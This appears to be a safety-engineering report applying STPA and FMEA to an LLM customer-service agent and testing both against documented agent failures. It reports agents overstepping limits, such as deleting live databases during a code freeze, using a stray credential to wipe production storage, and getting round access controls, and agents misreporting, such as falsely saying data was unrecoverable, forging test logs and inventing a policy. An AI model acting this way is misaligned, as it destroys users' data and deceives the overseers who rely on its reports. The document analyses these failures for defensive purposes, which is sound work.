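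The table already shows some gaps. The agent's only evidence of whether a refund went through is the reply to its own call, while the ledger that would confirm it goes to the owner. The vendor can change how the agent behaves, but the owner gets no reliable notice of it. Switching the agent off is also a command, and if only the owner has the password, nobody can give that command while the owner is on a plane. Carlucci and colleagues found something similar when they applied STECA, a relative of STPA for early designs, to the safety rules that AI companies publish. The rules named somebody who could widen an AI system's deployment but nobody who could narrow it. The companies may have such a person without saying so, but the shop's owner can check by asking five colleagues.

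### When a refund is unsafe

The third step is to find the unsafe control actions. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives them a fixed wording: who gives the command, whether they give or withhold it, what the command is, in what context, and which hazard results. His example is a car's computer that shifts into park while the car is moving. Shifting into park is normally harmless, so the context has to be part of the entry. The same is true of a refund:

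| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Agent does not issue a refund when the shop owes one | H-2 |
| Given | Agent issues a refund when the payment service has already refunded the order | H-1 |
| Given | Agent refunds one order when the customer means another | H-1, H-2 |
| Given | Agent issues a refund when the returns policy does not allow it | H-1 |
| Mistimed: too early | Agent issues a refund before the customer has sent the goods back | H-1 |
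| Mistimed: too late | Agent issues a refund after the customer's bank has already taken the money back from the shop | H-1 |
| Applied for too short a time | Agent refunds one item of a three-item return and stops | H-2 |
| Applied for too long | Agent keeps refunding items after the total has reached what the customer paid | H-1 |

The last two rows apply only because the agent may refund a parcel item by item. A single refund has no duration, so unlike braking, it cannot go on for too long. An analyst can leave a type empty if it does not fit the command.

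The double refund falls under the second row. The analyst asks when issuing a refund would be harmful, and most people would give "when we have already paid it" as one of their first answers. The method supplies only the four types, so the analyst still has to think of the context. Repeating the exercise with the command "send email" identifies the invented policy and the false confirmation.

### How the agent comes to pay twice

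An unsafe control action describes what goes wrong but not why. The fourth step supplies the causes as loss scenarios, which Thomas sorts into four classes according to where in the control loop the trouble lies. For the double refund they might be:

| Where the trouble lies | Loss scenario |
|---|---|
| The controller's decision | The context shows that the refund went through, but the customer complains that no money has arrived and the agent refunds again |
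| The feedback | The refund went through, but the context shows only a timeout |
| The path of the command | The agent issues one refund, and the shop's payment code sends it twice after a network error |
| The controlled process | The payment service receives one request and pays twice |

The timeout is the feedback scenario. Before the first call, the agent's process model, which is largely its context, correctly represents the order as not refunded. The payment service then issues the refund, but its reply never arrives. The shop's program stops waiting and adds a timeout error to the context. Nothing in the context shows that the refund went through, so the agent refunds the order again.

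According to Thomas, a process model can go wrong when a controller fails to update it, updates it wrongly or too late, or keeps a default value because no feedback has come. He also suggests asking what the controller assumes when feedback is missing. The agent treats a timeout as a failure even though the result is unknown, and this cause can be fixed.

The shop's missing rule is that it pays one refund per order. The Mars Polar Lander's software also lacked a rule. According to Thomas, the safety assessment missed this gap because it relied on failure-based methods, including a close relative of FMEA.

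### One refund per order

The owner could put that rule in several places. A line in the prompt would make a second refund less likely. A tool for looking up past refunds would give the agent the missing feedback, if the agent chose to use it. The strongest option is the payment code, the ordinary program that turns the agent's tool call into a request to the payment service, because every refund has to pass through it. The code could work like this:

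1. Before contacting the payment service, it records the order number. If it waited for a success message, a lost reply would leave no record.
2. If the order number is already on record, it refuses the new call and adds a message to the context explaining why.
3. After a timeout, it repeats the original request itself with the same reference number. Many payment services recognise a repeated reference and do not pay again.

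Without the last step, if the first call really had failed, the code would block every later attempt and the customer would never be paid. This is the first row of the table of unsafe refunds. It is worth checking any new constraint against that table before relying on it.

The rule also blocks some legitimate refunds, such as one for a second item returned from the same parcel. Limiting total refunds to the price of the order would let those through, but it would also allow a duplicate $80 refund on a $200 order. For a small shop, it is probably easiest to send any second refund on an order to the owner.

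This constraint handles three of the four scenarios, whatever the language model does. It cannot stop the payment service from paying twice on one request, so the nightly ledger comparison is still necessary. It also does not prevent the wrong-order refund, because a single refund on the wrong order satisfies the constraint. But an owner can test it as ordinary software, and the vendor's next update will not change it.

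### A language model as the controller

A controller in STPA has a control algorithm as well as a process model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) defines the algorithm as specifying how a controller selects commands, given its process model, feedback and other inputs. An agent's control algorithm is the model's weights and usually a random draw, and nobody can write it down as a set of rules.

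This makes it hard to rule anything out. A tool call is a string of *n* tokens, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the context and the tokens before it:

$$P(\text{call} \mid \text{context}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. A command's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the agent could issue any command its tools permit in any context. In practice, many programs discard the least likely tokens before sampling, and at temperature zero only the most likely token can be chosen. Some commands then become impossible in a particular context, but the owner cannot tell which, and a small change in wording may make them possible again.

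When a conventional controller gives an unsafe command despite correct feedback, Thomas has the analyst ask why it would make that decision and look for reasons in its design. For an agent, this question seldom has an answer that the shop can use. The owner does better to assume that every row in the table of unsafe refunds will happen at some point, and to ask what the tools allow and what data the context contains. That leads to limits such as these:

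- The refund tool accepts only orders belonging to the customer in the conversation.
- The payment code takes the amount from the order record, so the agent cannot choose it.
- The email tool sends only to the address on the order.
- The order lookup leaves out other customers' details, so the agent has none to reveal.

None of them requires a prediction of what the model will choose.

An owner who treated every possible command as equally worrying would take away all the tools and have no agent left. Measured failure rates show which limits are worth the trouble. STPA has also always included people as controllers, even though nobody can write down their decision rules. Barrett and colleagues make this comparison, but add that AI may differ from people in speed and in how far deception could scale. A shop assistant who once paid a refund twice would probably remember it, whereas the agent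 starts the next conversation with the same prompt as before.

There is little published practice to draw on. Barrett and colleagues leave automated AI controllers out of their study and treat the AI as the thing that people control, as do Carlucci and colleagues. In the shop's table, that matches the owner's control of the agent but not the agent's control of payments.

### The calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues analyse what an agent does with its tools, using the example of a calendar agent that reveals a user's medical appointment in an email. The appointment clashes with a colleague's work meeting with the user, and the agent asks the user before moving the meeting. The user agrees, but this approval does not prevent the leak because the agent asked only about the time of the meeting, not the contents of the email.

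To find such problems in advance, Doshi and colleagues adapt the opening steps of STPA. They list the people affected, write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value timely news, so another is a late notice. They then ask which behaviour of the agent could cause each loss, and arrive at two requirements. A language model can try to meet these, but a program cannot check them directly, so the researchers translate each into a stricter rule:

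| Requirement | Rule that a program can check |
|---|---|
| Emails about a change contain only the essential details, and no private information unless the user authorises it | An event's details are private to people who are not attending it. Anything derived from private data is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient |
| The agent promptly tells all other attendees about a change | One email to every attendee directly follows each change to an event |

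The privacy rule restricts the flow of data, and the notification rule restricts the order of tool calls. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so the privacy rule forbids sending him any information about it. Nobody has to judge whether the appointment is a sensitive subject.

Doshi and colleagues then sort rules into four kinds, which carry over to the shop quite easily:

| Kind | Calendar agent | A possible rule for the shop |
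|---|---|---|
| Block | Private data may not flow into an email | No second refund for an order |
| Require | After each change, one email goes to each attendee | After each successful refund, a notice goes to the customer |
| Allow | The first email to each attendee needs no confirmation that it is necessary | Refunds under $50 go through if the customer has one recent order |
| Confirm | The user decides whether an email may include private information | The customer confirms the order number if there are two recent orders |

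A program outside the agent would intercept every tool call and check it before it ran. This check requires information about which data is private and what each tool can do. The researchers propose adding this information to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to language models. Each tool would need labels for its abilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far to trust its output. The program could then stop private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user when a label reads "unsure".

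Enforcement is hard because anything in the context can influence anything the model writes. Once the agent has listed the day's events, any email it writes might draw on details of the medical appointment. A strict program would have to block every such email, but the notification rule requires one after every change. Doshi and colleagues suggest either hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes or accepting some risk by allowing emails based on approved templates. A template is safer if ordinary code fills it in using only the details of the moved meeting. The shop's worksheet has a similar remedy for the false confirmation.

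To check that their rules fit together, the researchers described the system in Alloy, a modelling tool based on logic. The description covers the steps of a run, the tools and the labelled messages, and defines a leak as private data reaching a tool that should not have it. Alloy then examined every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The rules still allowed harmless sequences, such as moving an event and emailing the participants.

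This demonstration used a formal model, with no language model or real calendar. The result depends on correct labels and on a program that intercepts every call, and a sequence longer than the limit could still contain a leak. The researchers plan to build that program and measure how often it would interrupt users. The shop has little need for Alloy to check a rule as simple as one refund per order, but it can follow the same steps as Doshi and colleagues, from a value to a loss, then to a requirement, and finally to something that code can enforce.

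### Ranking, judgement and length

STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, so its results are unranked. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) found no step in STPA that corresponds to FMEA's risk priority number. VTT, a Finnish research centre, covers prioritisation in its guide to STPA, but as an extension to the four steps.

The owner can still rank the entries by severity, because each unsafe control action is linked to a loss. Sulaman and colleagues rated their STPA hazards on three severity levels, and about 70% fell in the worst one, so the ranking was not very informative. However, they were studying a car's brakes, and a shop's losses vary more. The missing probabilities also matter less for an agent than for a machine, because an agent's failure rates change with the prompt and the model. If a choice between two fixes depends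 on frequency, the owner can test the specific situation in the table, such as a customer with two recent orders.

A more serious objection is that the results depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues concede that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which they think cannot eliminate judgement but should make it open to audit. Suppose one owner draws the payment code as a separate box and another treats it as part of the agent. The second owner has no path between the two to examine, and will probably miss the scenario in which the payment code sends a refund twice. The kind of audit Carlucci and colleagues have in mind could catch the omission, but only if the shop has a colleague who knows the code and can check the diagram.

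In a second set of slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), Thomas reports that sorting scenarios into the four fixed classes makes results more consistent and less dependent on the analyst, but that the extra rules take longer to teach. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons of FMEA teams in hospitals, because Thomas helped develop STPA and the slides contain no measurements.

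The list also grows quickly. Ten commands, four types of unsafe control action and four places for trouble make 160 combinations, before anyone considers different contexts. Thomas suggests starting with broad scenarios, looking for a solution to each, and adding detail only where none turns up. In the double refund example, once the payment code enforces one refund per order, the owner doesn't need to list every reason a reply might get lost. Carlucci and colleagues also kept their analysis at a high level to make it manageable. But a broad scenario can hide a detail that matters, such as whether the code records the order before or after the call. Even a detailed analysis may be incomplete, and Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis method that is guaranteed to find everything.

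### FMEA and STPA on the same system

Comparisons of the two methods show more clearly what each adds, although none of the three described here concerns a language-model agent. Sulaman and colleagues studied a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not react. One researcher used STPA and found 22 hazards. Another, who had not seen those results, used FMEA and found 21.

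The researchers then matched the two lists. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards corresponded to 11 of the STPA hazards, some of which were broader. That leaves eight hazards that appear only in the FMEA list and 11 only in the STPA list (the paper gives nine, apparently by subtracting 13 from 22). The FMEA-only hazards include failures to switch between automatic and manual braking, an operating system that responds too slowly, and an attacker posing as a sensor. The STPA-only hazards include a missing collision warning and three cases in which a false signal makes the car brake for no reason.

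These differences fit the way the methods work. Unwanted braking is a command given when it should not be, and an STPA analyst has to consider that possibility for every command. The operating system gives no commands of its own, so it is easy to leave out of a control structure, but it appears in a list of components. The STPA also described causes in more detail, including delayed messages. But the eight hazards it missed contradict the claim by Leveson and Thomas that STPA finds everything the older methods find. Each method had only one analyst, so some of the differences may come from the people. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had five in research.

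An experiment with students separates people from methods a little better. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its causes. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, and each group used a different method on each. Their task was to write safety requirements for the software:

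| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Share of requirement types covered | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Recall normally means the share of a complete list that someone finds. Here the three scores add up to 1, so they appear to be each method's share of all the requirements the students wrote. STPA therefore led to longer lists, but these may not have contained the most important requirements. Its lead over FMEA in the types covered was modest. Each method had only three group results, and the students, like a shop owner, had little experience of safety analysis.

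Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, come closest to the shop's situation, because they analysed a product built around a model whose inner workings they did not know. The product generates images from text. They applied both methods to the preparation of training data, the combination of the image model with safety filters, and the use of the product by an artist:

| | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
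|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the models | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

Using both FMEA and STPA, Rismani and colleagues found a problem they had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove text in other languages could also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, and the product would then serve artists from those groups badly. The researchers found FMEA especially thorough on the steps of a process. In the analysis of data preparation, however, they found problems between teams only with STPA, such as one team setting a filter's requirements too late for another to build it. In their STPA of the combined models, they also traced a badly set limit to missing feedback, because the product team never saw the filter's results on finished images. The same researcher led all six analyses with the same material,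 so the findings are not independent. The researchers also warn that results can change drastically depending on what an analysis includes.

Late requirements can easily arise in a shop. Suppose the owner shortens the returns period on the website on Monday but doesn't update the agent's copy of the policy until Friday. For four days the agent gives customers the old rule, because that is the rule in its context. An FMEA organised by the steps of a conversation has no obvious row for this mistake, which happens outside any conversation. In an STPA, "give the agent the returns policy" is one of the owner's commands, and "too late" is one of the ways it can be unsafe.

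## Documented agent failures tested against both methods

None of those comparisons involved a language-model agent. An analyst can also test both methods on documented agent failures, where the outcome is known, by asking whether either method would have identified it in advance.

### The test and its sources

Almost any accident looks predictable to someone who knows how it ended. To limit hindsight, the test uses only what the deployer knew beforehand and asks three questions about each method:

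1. Would its standard questions have produced an entry for the failure?
2. Would the entry have ranked high?
3. Would it have led to a control that stops the loss?

The standard question in FMEA is how each step could fail, and in STPA it is when each command would be unsafe and why. STPA has no ranking of its own, so the second question is answered using the severity of the loss. An entry such as "the agent does something harmful" is too vague to count because it suggests no control. A fact that the deployer could have looked up counts only if answering a standard question would have required looking it up.

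The scores are judgements made with knowledge of all six outcomes and do not come from the sources. A second analyst could reasonably change several of them.

Reports of agent failures also contain errors. Wang and colleagues, who built the ROGUE-AI replications, cite a headline about an AI agent deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The researchers checked 253 incident records and found that 168 were correct and 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

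Catalogues can repeat such errors. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-generated catalogue entry, the founder of a course website "lost 2.5 years of data". In the founder's own account, the data was restored a day later. The six cases below therefore rely as far as possible on accounts from the people involved, although founders and vendors have reasons to blame each other.

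### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app by describing it to Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the company's live database during a "code and action freeze". By SaaStr's account, the agent ran destructive commands after a database query returned empty results, wiping records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. SaaStr had repeated its instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then wrote that nobody could recover the data, and SaaStr nearly believed it. But SaaStr did recover the data, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes.

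SaaStr already knew that the agent ignored freezes, so an FMEA would have included a row for this failure with a high occurrence rating. But the severity rating would have been too low, perhaps a 4 on the shop's scale. SaaStr had never suspected that the preview and live versions of its app shared one database, so it would have expected a change during a freeze to cause only some rework. The obvious action would have been a firmer instruction, which SaaStr had already tried.

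In an STPA, the analyst would start from the loss of live customer data and look for commands that could cause it. "The agent changes a database when that database is the live one" is an easy entry to write, and it would give the analyst reason to ask whether the preview and the live app shared a database, which SaaStr had not asked. Anyone could have checked by adding a made-up record in the preview and looking for it in the live app, though an analyst who felt sure of the answer might still have skipped the check. Replit made separate databases standard only after the incident, so until then SaaStr would have had to keep live data off the platform or export a copy every night.

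PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives his side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The firm's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit mismatched credentials. Its fix was to delete a storage volume at the hosting provider, Railway, so it searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the live volume and the backups stored in it with a single request, which took nine seconds.

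Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been restricted. Crane created the token to manage web domains and received no warning that it could delete volumes. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that this token covered the whole account and that narrower ones existed, limited to a workspace, a project or one environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation now describes the account token as having the broadest scope. In both versions, PocketOS did not know that the token could delete live data.

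The accounts also differ on the damage, mainly because Crane wrote before Railway recovered all the data. About 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

An FMEA organised by steps has no row for this failure, because deleting a volume is not a step in repairing a test environment. The owner could add a row for the live database, with "data lost" as the failure mode, but would naturally list Railway's backups under present controls. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but an owner who had not read this would have thought the backups protected the data.

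STPA does only a little better. The analyst draws the commands that people meant the agent to have, and PocketOS never meant the agent to control live storage. The analyst would find the path through the stray token only by checking what every credential on the machine permits, a thorough step that a beginner could easily miss.

PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by running the agent where it could not read files containing credentials for live systems. A backup with another company would have limited the damage. Railway could also have helped by delaying the deletion. It already waited 48 hours before finalizing deletions made on its website, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for deletions requested by programs.

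When asked for an explanation, the PocketOS agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The model generated this list after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, although Crane presents it as a confession. The list is consistent with Crane's report that the agent had written rules against destructive commands.

The course website in the OECD catalogue is DataTalks.Club. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in the newsletter alexeyondata. On 26 February 2026, Grigorev had the coding agent Claude Code set up another site using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the infrastructure it manages. The agent advised a separate setup for the new site, but Grigorev added the site to the setup that ran the course platform,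 to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

The deletion then took several steps:

1. The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform had no record of the platform and began building everything again.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform files to the new computer. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform.
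4. The agent announced that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this was simpler than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it run.

The command removed the platform, its database and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it after 24 hours.

Both methods easily produce an entry for this failure. In an FMEA, "delete the duplicates" is a step, and deleting something else is the most obvious way for it to fail. If the owner rates severity 10 and occurrence 2, the Action Priority depends on the detectability rating. Nobody could overlook a missing platform, which suggests a rating of 2 and a Low priority. If detection means catching the command before it takes effect, the rating is 10 and the priority is High, because nobody would catch it in time. An owner who counted on the nightly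 backups would probably choose the rating of 2.

STPA fits this case unusually well because Terraform's state file is a process model. An analyst using STPA asks what happens if a process model is missing or wrong, and both happened that evening. Answering that question leads to controls that Grigorev later adopted, including storing the state file online, protecting against deletion, and letting only a person run destructive commands.

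Whether an analysis would have changed anything is less clear. The agent had already recommended the separation that would probably have prevented the loss, and Grigorev had rejected it to save a few dollars a month. Few people would start an STPA at ten in the evening before moving a website, so someone would have needed to analyse the use of Terraform beforehand.

A recent copy of the data that the agent's credentials could not access would have limited all three losses, whatever caused the deletion. The copy also has to work when restored. Grigorev now tests this every night with a program that restores the database from its backup and runs a simple query on it.

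### A bill, an invented policy and a silent assistant

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) summarises a developer's report of a $2,400 Microsoft Azure bill that built up over six months. Claude Code set up a database for a 35-megabyte development dataset without checking the size of the data, the prices or what already existed. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated other services and gave no warning. The whole environment should have cost about $30.

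Anyone who has paid for cloud services could plausibly list "Chooses a larger database than the task needs" as an FMEA row, but it would probably rank low. A month of the database costs $375, which is a severity of 5 on the shop's scale, and a developer who expects to read the monthly bill would rate detectability 2 or 3. Action Priority is then Low unless the owner also expects the mistake to be frequent. The rating is wrong because it covers only one month, and the loss keeps growing until somebody checks.

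STPA handles a slow loss better than FMEA. A paid database keeps running, so the analyst has to consider what happens if it runs for too long. The analyst then looks for missing feedback, which means asking who sees the cost, and when. A budget alert would provide that feedback, and at $375 a month, one set at $50 would go off on about the fourth day.

The Cursor case closely resembles the shop's invented policy. In April 2025, users of this code editor were unexpectedly logged out and wrote to customer support. Fortune reported that "Sam" replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy, but the policy did not exist and Sam was an AI. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael Truell apologised for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its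 Usage Policy*. According to eWeek, a security update had caused the logouts.

Both methods produce this entry. Made-up answers were a familiar fault of language models by 2025, so listing them in an FMEA would take no special insight. As with the shop, the row ranks Medium if the owner pictures one misled customer and High if the owner pictures everyone who asks about the same problem.

The shop's remedy, adding the written policy to the context, might have failed at Cursor, because users were asking about a fault that no policy covered. A stricter rule that the bot explain only what its documents cover and pass other questions to a person would probably have worked. This rule is less firm than a limit in code, because a language model still has to judge what the documents cover. An STPA would also have drawn attention to the security update, because telling the support bot about such changes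 is one of the company's own commands. If the company doesn't issue that command, the bot answers questions with an outdated process model.

In the sixth case, a personal assistant described by Wu finished handling an alert and wrote "task complete" into a workspace file whose name happened to be reserved. Whenever that file had content, the program running the agent instructed the model to answer with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention, and the messaging gateway removed the code word before sending the reply. For 13 hours, the user received an empty answer to every message, although each component was working as designed.

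For the step "write a note", an analyst using FMEA would think of a wrong note or a missing one. They would list "the note switches off all replies" only if they knew about the reserved name, and in that case they would have blocked the name. STPA does not lead to the cause either, but it does lead to the outcome, because "the agent does not reply when the user has written" is a withheld command, and the path from the agent to the user is one of the places to examine. The analyst might then have a separate program send a test message every hour and raise an alarm if no text comes back. With that check, the silence would have lasted about an hour. Wu's fix prevents the silence by stopping the agent's file tools from writing to any file with a special function.

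The six results are:

| Case | FMEA | STPA | Control that would have sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | Entry, but with severity too low; no adequate control | Entry, ranked high; leads to a control if the owner checks which database is live | Live data where the agent cannot reach it |
| PocketOS | Only a general "data lost" row, which the backups make look safe | Entry only if the analyst checks what every credential permits | No credentials for live systems within the agent's reach |
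| DataTalks.Club | Entry, ranked Low or High; backups look like an adequate control | Entry, ranked high; leads to a control | Only a person runs destructive commands, after checking what they will remove |
| Azure bill | Entry, ranked low; probably no control | Entry, ranked in the middle; leads to a control | Budget alert at $50 |
| Cursor support bot | Entry, ranked Medium or High; probably leads to a control | The same, and also points to the update | Bot passes on questions its documents do not cover |
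| Reserved file | No entry | Outcome but not cause; control shortens the silence | Agent cannot write to reserved files |

By this scoring, FMEA leads to a sufficient control in one case and STPA in four. The true gap is probably smaller. STPA requires the analyst to supply the context in which a command is harmful, which is much easier when they know what happened. The cases also disadvantage FMEA, since four of them involve coding or cloud work with no fixed list of steps, whereas the shop's agent has five steps and a few tools. A fairer trial would give analysts only the facts up to the day before each incident and have them complete both analyses. It would also count the entries for things that never went wrong, because a method that lists every conceivable failure would always pass the first question.

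### Larger collections of failures

Six well-known cases may be unusual, so it helps to compare them with larger collections. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 problem reports that users filed on GitHub about 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures in everyday use. Al Hasan and Biswas rated the severity of 326 of them as high or critical. Over 65% arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems, tasks that let it change things.

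The table shows the three most common types, along with three kinds of false report. One incident can count under several:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Got round access controls | 100 | 18.3% |
| Claimed without evidence to have done something | 86 | 15.7% |
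| Forged evidence, such as a fake test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| Presented flawed or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |

As in other collections of incidents, the percentages are shares of reports, not failure rates. People are more likely to file a report when the damage is serious, so the collection probably overstates severity.

The top row matters for any worksheet that lists "the prompt forbids it" under present controls. Eleven warnings at SaaStr and written rules at PocketOS did not stop the agents. In the ROGUE-AI replications, harm still occurred in most sessions where a rule was repeated. An owner can keep such rules but should not lower an occurrence rating because of them without a test.

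The false reports affect recovery as well as detection. SaaStr's agent falsely said that no rollback existed, and a less persistent owner might have given up on the data. A deployment should therefore have written, tested steps for undoing each serious failure, so that nobody has to ask the agent during an emergency.

Al Hasan and Biswas also reviewed 185 papers on the safety of code-writing models, published from 2020 to 2025. None covered agents that destroy data or falsely claim to have finished a task, so a list of failure modes compiled from that research would have missed some of the most common complaints. User reports are a better source for now, but they have gaps too. Only two of the 547 incidents involved buying far too much computing capacity, perhaps because such a loss can go unnoticed for months.

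A second collection, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), extends beyond programming. It started from 3,754 records in two public incident databases and kept 695 in which a deployed system had failed the people who used or encountered it. A person took part at each step in 453 of these, while in the other 242 the agent acted on its own between points of human involvement. The paper sorts the incidents into 12 failure modes, all of which occurred in both groups. In 261 incidents, the system went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

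Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that deployment matters as well as the model, because it affects whether people understand what the agent may do, notice what it is doing, can halt it and can reverse the result. In an STPA, an analyst can check these four points for any command. Grigorev could see the destroy command before it ran and could have stopped it, but did not know what it would remove and could not undo it. At PocketOS, the deletion was over before anyone could step in.

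Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm in the ROGUE-AI collection, 62 involved no attacker, and neither did any of the six cases above. In those 62, the agent was doing what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard. A small deployer with one afternoon for analysis should probably spend most of it examining the agent's everyday tasks, unless the agent handles payments or secrets that strangers would want to steal.

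### Fifteen incidents and the checks that missed them

Wu provides the strongest evidence against predicting agent failures. Partway through the eight weeks, Wu went back over the first 15 incidents and asked whether the system's automatic checks, as they stood before each one, could have caught it:

| Result | Incidents out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Existing checks would have prevented it | 0 |
| Existing checks would have given partial warning | 2 |
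| It lay in a category that nobody had thought of | 12 |
| Checks added later at least partly block a repeat | 13 |

Wu concludes that such checks are good at stopping old failures from returning and cannot predict new ones.

The zero is weaker evidence against the checks than it looks, because a list of incidents can hardly include failures that a check prevented. The 12 incidents with no relevant check are more informative. They are most of the cases, and writing the existing checks more carefully would not have helped.

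Nobody carried out an FMEA or an STPA on Wu's system, so the audit does not test either method directly. The audit's checks were mostly based on past experience, whereas an analyst using FMEA or STPA goes through every step or command, including those that have never caused trouble. This difference could have mattered in another of Wu's incidents. A new daily job passed its tests and went into the register of jobs but never ran, because the last step, adding a line to the scheduler, depended on somebody remembering it. In an STPA, the analyst would have to consider "the scheduler does not start the job" as a withheld command.

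Wu also had some success with a deliberate search for weaknesses, which is closer to what the two methods involve. The search used 16 destructive scenarios, ten based on known incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The system caught all 16, but only after the blind-spot scenarios had led to new checks. The search therefore found some gaps before an incident exposed them, though it cannot show how many gaps nobody suspected.

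The hospital studies described earlier are more direct evidence about FMEA. Their worksheets missed 41% and 34% of reported incidents, well below the 80% in Wu's audit, but they covered established procedures that staff knew well. An agent is newer and its surroundings change faster, so a small deployer should probably expect to miss more than the hospitals did. An owner who completes a worksheet once and then adds rows only when something goes wrong will end up with a list much like the one Wu audited.

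How many failures count as unforeseen depends on how broadly the analyst describes them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests the search missed about 230 in all. None of the 23 needed a new failure mode. Nearly all of Wu's silent failures would fit under one of the existing modes, "failure goes undetected". Almost no failure is unforeseen when described that broadly, but an owner can't tell from a row with that title what to build. The mechanisms behind Wu's failures were the unforeseen part, such as a reserved filename or a malformed character, and no worksheet will list all of those.

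Some controls work even when the owner does not know how a failure would happen. A backup held with another company protects against both a stray token and a wrong state file. An hourly test message reveals that replies have stopped, whether the cause is a reserved filename or a crashed server. An owner can justify either control using only the list of losses from the first step of an STPA.

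## Time, skill and drafting by language models

An owner can write down the shop's losses in about an hour. The rest of either analysis takes longer, and in a shop of six people that time comes out of everyone's other work.

### Google's hours

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, use STPA on ordinary software to prevent outages. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) summarises the company's 2021 account of a pilot, written by Tim Falzone and John Thomas. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Google estimates that doing the analysis before launch would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The work would have taken about 350 hours in total if each engineer spent one day a week on it, and about 870 if each spent half of every week.

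Later analyses seem to have been shorter. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) puts the effort at engineer-weeks per analysis. The most detailed figures concern a planned system for adding road closures to Google Maps. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), presented at a workshop in March 2026, reports that 26 engineer-hours of analysis found seven critical flaws in a design that colleagues had already approved.

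In *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an interview on Google's podcast The Prodcast, Klein, who ran that analysis, describes one of the flaws. The program would receive a file of all active closures, compare it with the previous file and add whatever was new to the map. If the request to add a closure failed, the next comparison would show no difference, so the closure would never appear and Google Maps would send drivers into a parade. The designers had assumed that the previous file always matched the map. The shop's false confirmation involves a similar mistake, since the agent treats an attempted refund as a completed one.

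The first session with the developers lasted 90 minutes and found about three of the seven flaws. Five engineers spent about 27 hours in all and covered roughly 20% of the control structure. Those hours include the repairs, which were quick because the system existed only as a design document. A team whose agent is already running would need more time because it would have to change code.

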